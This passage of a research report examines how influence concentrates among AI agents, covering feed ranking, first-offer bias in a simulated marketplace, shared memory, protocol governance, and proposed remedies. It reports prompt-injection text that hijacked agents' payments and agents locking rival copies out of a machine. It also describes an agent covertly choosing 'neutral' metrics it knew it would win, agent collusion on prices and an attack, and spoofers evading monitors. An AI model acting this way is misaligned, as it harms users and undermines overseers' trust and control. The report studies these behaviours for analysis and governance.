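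Without a wrong agent, narrow attention lowered the HiddenBench groups' scores by only 14 percentage points. Most of the drop from 73% to 8% therefore came from combining narrow attention with a hub that the researchers had made unreliable. If the hub had always given the right answer, narrow attention could have looked like an advantage.

Exposure prices helped a lot when attention was narrow, but reduced accuracy when it was wide and there was little to correct. They also worked less well in larger games of Werewolf. With 16 players and one price adjustment per round, accuracy under narrow attention rose from zero to only 18%. Removing the false accusation did no better, at 16%, so the main problem in the larger game was probably that players saw too few of the clues.

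Adding agents didn't reduce the influence of a wrong hub. With narrow attention, HiddenBench groups were right 8% of the time with 8 or 16 members and 5% of the time with 24. Wider attention sometimes lowered accuracy. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and removed the wrong agent, accuracy fell from 55% to 33% as attention widened. They suggest that having more to read can hurt a weaker model's performance.

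Language models write messages and don't compute weighted averages, so Liu and colleagues also checked whether the formula predicted the models' behaviour. In a simpler task, agents estimated a number over several rounds. The formula's weighted average accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' final estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average of the starting estimates. Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on how far agents could drift from the formula. All 254 sets of results stayed within the limit, but it had been fitted to those same results and was often too loose to be informative. The limit doesn't apply to the puzzles and the Werewolf games, because it holds only if agents keep giving some weight to their starting opinions.

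In another test, agents in a network each had to pick a colour different from their neighbours' colours. Most were weak models, but two were stronger. With 50 agents, there were about 11 fewer clashes when the stronger two had the best-connected positions than when they had the least-connected ones. This advantage hardly changed when the researchers varied the effect of standing or added exposure prices, so it seems to come from having many neighbours rather than from how attention is divided.

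The effect of attention also depended on the task. In debates where every agent could work out an answer alone, accuracy rose only from 30% to 37% as attention widened. In a fishing game with no private clues to pool, groups managed their fish stock successfully at every attention setting.

### Choosing what to read

A popularity count can affect what agents choose even when they can see all the options. Chupilkin tested this in September 2026 with the 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received every title and abstract in random order and could choose any number of papers to read in full.

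The experiment had ten communities, each with 100 agents that chose papers one after another. In five communities, agents chose independently. In the other five, they also saw how many earlier agents in their own community had chosen each paper. Each agent was a fresh call to the model with no memory, so agents could affect one another only through these counts.

| | Independent | Counts visible |
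|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once, average per community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers chosen at least once in any of the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Average Gini coefficient of choices | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Average difference between two communities | 7.3% | 10.6% |

The last row gives the share of one community's choices that would have to move to other papers to match another community's distribution.

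All five communities with visible counts had shorter reading lists and more concentrated choices than any of the independent ones. The shorter lists don't explain the concentration, because the Gini coefficients barely changed when Chupilkin randomly removed choices until every community had the same number. Removing choices also shrank the gap between the two figures in the last row by about two-fifths, so part of the apparent unpredictability came from having fewer choices to compare.

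The reason agents chose fewer papers is less clear. They might have skipped papers because their counts were low, or the mention of other agents might have made them more selective. The first agent in each community saw only zeros, so its choices could in principle distinguish these explanations. Those five agents chose two fewer papers on average than their independent counterparts, but the margin of error was about five papers either way.

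Most of the inequality existed without social information. Copies of one model tend to favor the same abstracts, and every agent in both conditions chose one particular paper. Visible counts barely changed the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two conditions, but they concentrated choices near the top. On average, 80% of choices went to about 13 papers in communities with visible counts and about 23 in independent ones.

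Chance also had more lasting effects when agents could see the counts. In those communities, a paper that was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents was still about 3 points more popular than expected among the remaining ninety, compared with only 0.2 points in the independent communities.

### A random head start

In a second experiment, Chupilkin assigned early popularity at random. He picked 20 papers that had been moderately popular in the independent communities and created ten pairs of new communities, with ten agents in each community. In one community of each pair, ten of the papers started with five invented selections and the other ten with none. In the other community, the two sets of papers were swapped. Agents could still choose from all 114 papers.

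Agents chose papers with a head start 60% of the time and the same papers without one 14% of the time. The difference was 45.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.2 to 49.9, and it appeared in all ten pairs. Because each paper was compared with itself, differences in quality can't explain the result.

The 45.6 points combine two effects, since a head start for some papers may draw choices away from the others. The experiment had no community where all 20 papers started level, so it can't separate the gain from the loss. The papers were also in the middle range, where agents are easiest to sway, whereas a paper that every agent already favoured could gain little from five extra selections.

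### Comparison with the human music market

Chupilkin modelled his first experiment on the artificial music market of Salganik, Dodds and Watts. In both experiments, visible counts made choices more unequal and increased the differences between communities.

However, even without seeing any counts, the AI agents made much more unequal choices than people did. Their choices had a Gini coefficient of 0.753, compared with 0.24 for people choosing from songs in random order. Papers and songs are not directly comparable, and many of the papers attracted nobody, but one would expect a gap this large when a single model makes every choice. A population of different models might start out less unequal.

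The counts may also have worked differently. In the music market, they mainly affected which songs people tried. The AI agents received every abstract, so limited exposure can't explain why they followed the counts. They may have taken popularity as evidence of quality, or as a sign of what the group expected of them.

The agents also gave up nothing to choose a paper and never had to read one, so the experiment measures planned attention and can't show whether popular papers would have influenced their beliefs. The agents' choices had little in common with economists' behaviour. Their correlation with the papers' citations was 0.29 in the independent communities and 0.24 in the others, and their correlation with downloads was close to zero.

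In the later music experiment, false popularity didn't sustain itself across the whole market. The AI communities with head starts were much smaller, with ten agents each. By the end, a paper with a head start displayed about 11 selections on average, compared with between one and two for a paper without one. The head start's advantage was 43 percentage points among the first five agents and 48 among the last five, so it had not begun to fade. Ten agents are too few to tell whether it eventually would.

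## Who controls the channels, and proposals to spread influence, 2025 to 2026

Chupilkin gave research papers a lasting advantage by displaying five fake selections. A real platform's operator could do the same, or get a similar effect without false information by changing what agents see first. The table lists six ways a company, or sometimes an agent, can influence many agents at once. "Demonstrated" means researchers have observed the effect among AI agents. "Argued" means the case rests on reasoning or comparisons with human institutions.

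| Point of control | How it becomes influence | Who usually holds it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a feed | Decides which posts agents read | The platform's operator | Demonstrated in small experiments, argued for live platforms |
| Running a registry or search | Decides which agents others can find | The marketplace's operator | Demonstrated in simulation |
| Hosting shared memory | Can add, alter or withhold records | Whoever runs the server | Spread of false records demonstrated, deliberate use by a host argued |
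| Assigning work | Decides what others spend their time on | A coordinating agent, or the developer who appointed it | Mixed |
| Setting a message or identity standard | Decides which messages and senders count as valid | For the main protocols, an industry foundation | Mostly argued |
| Supplying the model | Shapes how every agent running on it responds | A few AI developers | Similar behaviour demonstrated, deliberate steering argued |

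The evidence on feeds comes from a laboratory experiment and an inference from Moltbook. In the experiment, by Liu and colleagues, groups with a misinformed hub solved far fewer puzzles when software withheld most messages. Li estimated that most first contacts between agents on Moltbook came through the feed of new posts, but researchers could not change the feed's ranking to measure its effect.

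### A market where the first offer usually wins

The most detailed figures on the order in which agents receive information come from a simulated market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, had language model agents shop on behalf of customers while other agents sold on behalf of businesses. A purchase works as follows:

1. The customer's agent searches a list of businesses, which shows their names and descriptions.
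2. It writes to the businesses it chooses, for example to ask about prices or parking.
3. Their agents answer its questions or send a formal offer that lists items and prices.
4. The customer's agent pays for an offer.

The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the usual price of the items, minus what the agent paid. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing, so the customer lost the whole price.

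To see whether agents favoured businesses at the top of the search results, the researchers moved three identical businesses between the three positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, chose the business in third position in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, and seldom chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time under some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

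Bansal and colleagues describe the general pattern as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for "response speed over quality". That may overstate the result. If the competing offers were as alike as the businesses in the position test, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. A better test of whether speed beats quality would check whether agents still ignored later offers that were cheaper or more suitable.

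Another experiment provides indirect evidence that customers did lose out. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents wrote to less suitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. But most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so the models may instead have become worse at choosing which ones to contact.

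These results suggest how much power the marketplace's operator would have, since its software delivers every message. If offers from three equally good sellers arrived in random order, each would win about a third of the sales. On the figures above, a seller whose offer always arrived first would win at least 60%, and one whose offer always arrived third would win about 13% or less. An operator could produce this difference by briefly delaying some messages, without changing their text or the search rankings. The experiment did not test this, because the sellers' speed determined the order, but it is a small inference from the results.

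The same simulation could test the simple remedy of holding all offers until a deadline and then delivering them together. This might remove most of the advantage of being first, because position in a list had little effect on the leading models' choices.

Which businesses appear in the results matters even when their order doesn't. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the best possible outcome when they were given the three best matches for their requests, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. An operator that left the best matches out of the results would therefore harm those businesses and the customers.

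An operator can also protect customers by screening what businesses write. Some businesses in the simulation claimed false awards in their descriptions or included text disguised as system instructions to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the disguised instructions often redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o and two small models. A registry that removed such text would need the power to reject a business's description, which it could also use against honest competitors.

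Developers have since released newer versions of all these models, and the simulated agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases. The size of the first-offer advantage may therefore have changed.

### Shared memory and the power to assign work

Whoever hosts a shared memory can mislead agents unintentionally. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a small test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining accuracy each time. A shared memory that replaces old messages with summaries, and later summarises those summaries, could lose facts in the same way.

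People can also spread false information deliberately. The same report describes an experiment by Ju and colleagues (2024), who altered one agent's parameters so that it treated a falsehood as knowledge. The falsehood spread through group chats and persisted when agents saved and later retrieved it. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at every step, it would pass a million after 20 steps.

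The attackers in these experiments were members of the group. A host could edit the records directly, without having to persuade anyone to pass them on. The closest example of a host's influence is the mistaken town hall record in Emergence World, which led agents to spend days preparing for a newcomer that never arrived.

The power to assign work depends more on whether other agents cooperate. When Anthropic had groups of Claude agents build a fantasy game, it told some groups that one agent was the CEO and the others should take assignments from it. Other groups had prescribed roles or organised themselves. The structure made little difference to the games, which were all bad. On the July message board, a coordinator that nobody had appointed sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. A title may therefore matter less than having work that others want to do. But the quality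 of a game doesn't show whether agents obeyed their CEO, which may have had their full cooperation and still managed them badly.

Permissions can give an agent control that a title does not. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. Some agents won by revoking the others' access to the machine. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in this kind of force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But some Mythos agents locked the others out before negotiating, so more capable models did not always avoid force.

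### Who governs the protocols

Agents from different companies need common formats to work together. The two best-known standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents send each other messages and tasks. Whoever controls a standard can decide what a valid message contains and how a sender proves its identity. A company with sole control of a standard could change it to suit its own products.

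Both protocols now belong to the same industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, though they reached it by different routes:

- **MCP.** Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. It contributed MCP when the Linux Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects.
- **A2A.** Google's protocol became a separate Linux Foundation project on 23 June 2025, according to MCPowered's *agentic ai foundation*. It moved to the new foundation in August 2026, as Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026) reports.

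The Agentic AI Foundation has grown from 49 members at its launch to 146 in February 2026 and more than 250 by August. Its top-tier members include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February, the foundation appointed David Nalley of AWS to chair its governing board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

No single company now owns either protocol, but members may not have equal influence. According to Agnost AI, a software company, members provide the money, the board decides strategy and each project makes its own technical decisions. MCPowered adds that the original maintainers still direct most technical work in practice. Technical decisions can have large effects on users. The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 "marks a break" with earlier ones, particularly for services spread over several servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*.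 Users had to adopt the change or stay on an older version.

The foundation's power over agents is also limited, because a protocol doesn't rank posts, choose search results or store anyone's history. An agent that can send messages to every marketplace may still depend on one of them for most of its customers. Under30CEO also notes that identity and permissions remain hard problems. There is little direct evidence of what happens when someone sets an identity standard for agents. The nearest case is from the July board, where 18 other agents soon followed CDA's call for signatures.

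### Few models and unequal agents

Agents that use open protocols may still all depend on the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that the high cost of building leading models will leave many agents running on a few of them. Such a model is a hub even if its agents never exchange messages, because a single update to it could change how they all behave, introduce the same security flaw into all of them, or cut many of them off from one another.

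Anthropic's agents chose identical branch names, which shows that copies of a model can act alike. No developer has been shown to use this similarity to steer a market or a social network. Competition may limit the concentration of influence, since some newer developers have built strong models more cheaply.

A second concern is that AI systems may increasingly choose to deal with each other instead of people, because AI systems answer faster, cost less or use compatible formats. The report compares this to preferential attachment and warns that AI systems could become more central to a network than anyone intended. The first-offer bias could have this effect in a market with both human and AI sellers, because an AI seller can usually reply before a human has read the message.

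Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, are more concerned with differences between agents. They cite preliminary evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. They fear a feedback loop in which wealthy people and companies buy better agents, which make them wealthier. This loop is plausible but has not been observed. Speed could make it worse, because agents can negotiate far more often than people. If a user's lead grew by 1% with every deal, it would multiply by 2.7 after 100 deals and by about 21,000 after 1,000. Real markets would stop this growth long before then, as good opportunities ran out or rivals bought similar agents.

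*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that money may buy influence more directly as models come to perform better with more computation, because an owner can pay for a more powerful agent or for more agents. The report suggests government subsidies for those who would otherwise lack access to AI.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which every user's agent gets an equal budget of a special currency. The agents bid for shared resources such as computing power or data, and each spends more on what its own user values. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Even with equal budgets, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, a more capable agent might bid more cleverly or get more out of what it bought, and people without agents would have nobody to bid for them.

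### Opening up the ranking

The simplest ways to limit an operator's power over a feed are to publish the ranking rule, so that outsiders can check whether it favours certain accounts, and to let each agent's owner choose between rankings, such as the newest posts, the most popular posts or a random selection. Neither measure would directly limit how much attention a source could receive, whereas Liu and colleagues' exposure price would.

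There appears to be no published test of either version on AI agents. The human music market experiment offers some support, since downloads were more equal when songs appeared in random order than when the website sorted them by popularity. But participants in that experiment could not choose the order themselves.

Letting owners choose a ranking may also help less than supporters hope. Most owners might keep the default, and if they left the decision to their agents, copies of one model would probably choose the same ranking. Publishing a rule also makes it easier to exploit, because anyone who knows that the feed rewards early votes can register idle accounts to cast them. Having more options can also lead to worse decisions, since agents in Magentic Marketplace made worse purchases when they saw 100 businesses instead of three.

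### Identity and reputation that can move

An agent with hundreds of good reviews on one marketplace may be unable to leave because it would have to start again elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues propose to let agents take their reputations with them. Each agent would have a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner controls and that leads to the keys needed to check its signatures. Its reputation would consist of signed statements called verifiable credentials:

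1. A marketplace signs a credential stating that a seller completed a transaction.
2. The seller keeps the credential and can take it to any other marketplace.
3. A buyer there checks the signature and decides whether to trust the marketplace that issued it.

Portable reputations would weaken a marketplace's hold over its sellers, because leaving would no longer erase a seller's record. But they would also give power to the issuers whose credentials buyers trust. If most buyers accepted credentials from only two marketplaces, sellers would still need the approval of one of them. Portable reputations could even increase inequality, since an agent that became popular early on one platform would start with an advantage on the next.

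With software agents, it is harder to tell whose reputation a credential records. An owner could replace the model behind a trusted name, or abandon a name with a bad record and register another. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Idowu and colleagues that lists this "identity fluidity" among the open problems in preventing collusion between agents. A credential could also name the model version, but then a routine update might erase an honest seller's reputation.

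One person could also create thousands of agents that vouch for each other. Tomašev and colleagues therefore discuss requiring proof that a unique human is behind an account, which some systems obtain by scanning the person's iris. This requirement could prevent one person from registering any number of agents, as was possible on Moltbook. They also raise the possibility of making it illegal to do business with unregistered agents, so that regulators could expel agents that break the rules. Whoever kept the register would then decide which agents could trade.

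### A mix of models

One way to reduce dependence on a single supplier is to use several. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends a greater variety of models, along with gradual updates and monitoring for agents that begin to fail in the same way. With more variety, a flaw in one model would affect only some of the agents, and no developer could change the behaviour of all of them at once.

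The results from Magentic Marketplace suggest that mixing models would protect a market from some failures but not others. Disguised instructions redirected GPT-4o's payments but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some buyers in a market that used both would have been largely unaffected. But every model favoured the first offer, so mixing them wouldn't have removed that bias. Similarly, the judgments of the nine-model panel described earlier were worth only about two independent votes. Developers train their models on overlapping data and sometimes on text that other models wrote, so different models can make the same mistakes.

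Using a variety of models can also conflict with equality. If some models negotiate better than others, some users will have weaker representatives. Copies of a single model would start with equal ability, although some users could still pay for more computation.

### Public forums for agreeing on practice

After its agents flooded a job queue, Anthropic suggested a forum where they could agree in advance on a fair rate of requests. Anthropic warned that success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives, and on how inclined the model was to cooperate.

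Its game-building experiment suggests that a forum alone is not enough. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mostly by staying out of each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted. Every group had a forum and a shared code repository, so the differences probably came from the models.

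Agents can also use a forum to agree on something harmful. Making the forum public helps outsiders see this but doesn't prevent it. The July board helped agents attack Hugging Face, and the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices through a public board even without private messages.

A procedure that looks fair may still favour the agent that proposes it. In several of Anthropic's conflicts over which programming language to use, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a contest over whose program performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, reasoned that it should choose measures that seemed neutral but that Rust was likely to win. It also warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The others accepted the result and gave up their own assignments. The contest ended the conflict without force, but the choice of measures had largely decided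 the winner.

### Monitoring the whole group

Developers may miss problems like these if they test agents only one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes tracking how often AI systems interact with people and with one another, whether they form clusters, and how central they become. It also recommends public records of which services depend on which models. An authority could use such records to calculate the effective number of suppliers. If four developers supplied 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the agents in a market, the effective number would be about 2.8.

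To speed up responses, Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated overseers would watch transactions and enforce simple rules. A second automated level could freeze an account while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the difficult cases. The system would need a record of agents' actions that nobody could alter. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing the system first in small, supervised markets, such as one that allocates water in a farming district.

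Influence is harder to measure than the number of votes or messages. On a live platform, only the operator can easily withhold messages to measure their influence, so an outside monitor would depend on the company it was supposed to check.

Agents may also adapt to whatever the monitor measures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes work by Wang and Wellman (2020) on spoofing, in which traders place misleading orders to move a price. As the detectors improved, the simulated spoofers learned to evade them, but their deceptions became less effective. Monitoring can therefore reduce harm even when it doesn't catch everyone. Automated overseers might also collude with the agents they watch, or share their blind spots if they run on the same model.

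### One channel or many

Several of these proposals work best if agents share one channel, but that would also give the channel's operator the most power. With a single channel, an overseer can see patterns that no one would notice in scattered conversations and can apply the same rules to everyone. Expelling an agent has little effect if it can continue elsewhere under another name. The July board also helped investigators, who could reconstruct much of the attack because the agents had left their messages and files in one place.

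But that board also made it easier for agents to join the attack. A shared channel can spread a harmful plan or a false record to everyone before an overseer reacts. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading probably helped turn a fall in prices into a sudden collapse. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separate markets, perhaps with their own currencies, to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. Separate channels also let agents move to another channel if an operator treats them unfairly.

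Open protocols are a compromise that lets many companies run channels under the same rules, as they do with email. Tomašev and colleagues favour open standards for this reason, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that minimum standards could help prevent lock-in. Even with these measures, most agents may still gather on the channels that already have the most agents, and services that want to exclude the same offenders need someone to keep a shared list of them.

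How much of this compromise is achievable depends on whether different bodies can hold the separate powers. A foundation could maintain the protocol, competing companies could rank posts and run searches, and an independent auditor could inspect the records without being able to change them. Supporters of a single channel can object that divided responsibility slows the response to an emergency, when someone may have to freeze thousands of accounts within seconds, though opponents can answer that an operator with that power could also silence thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong. A supervised trial could compare the two arrangements by releasing the same false claim into both and measuring how long each takes to contain it and how many innocent agents each shuts out.
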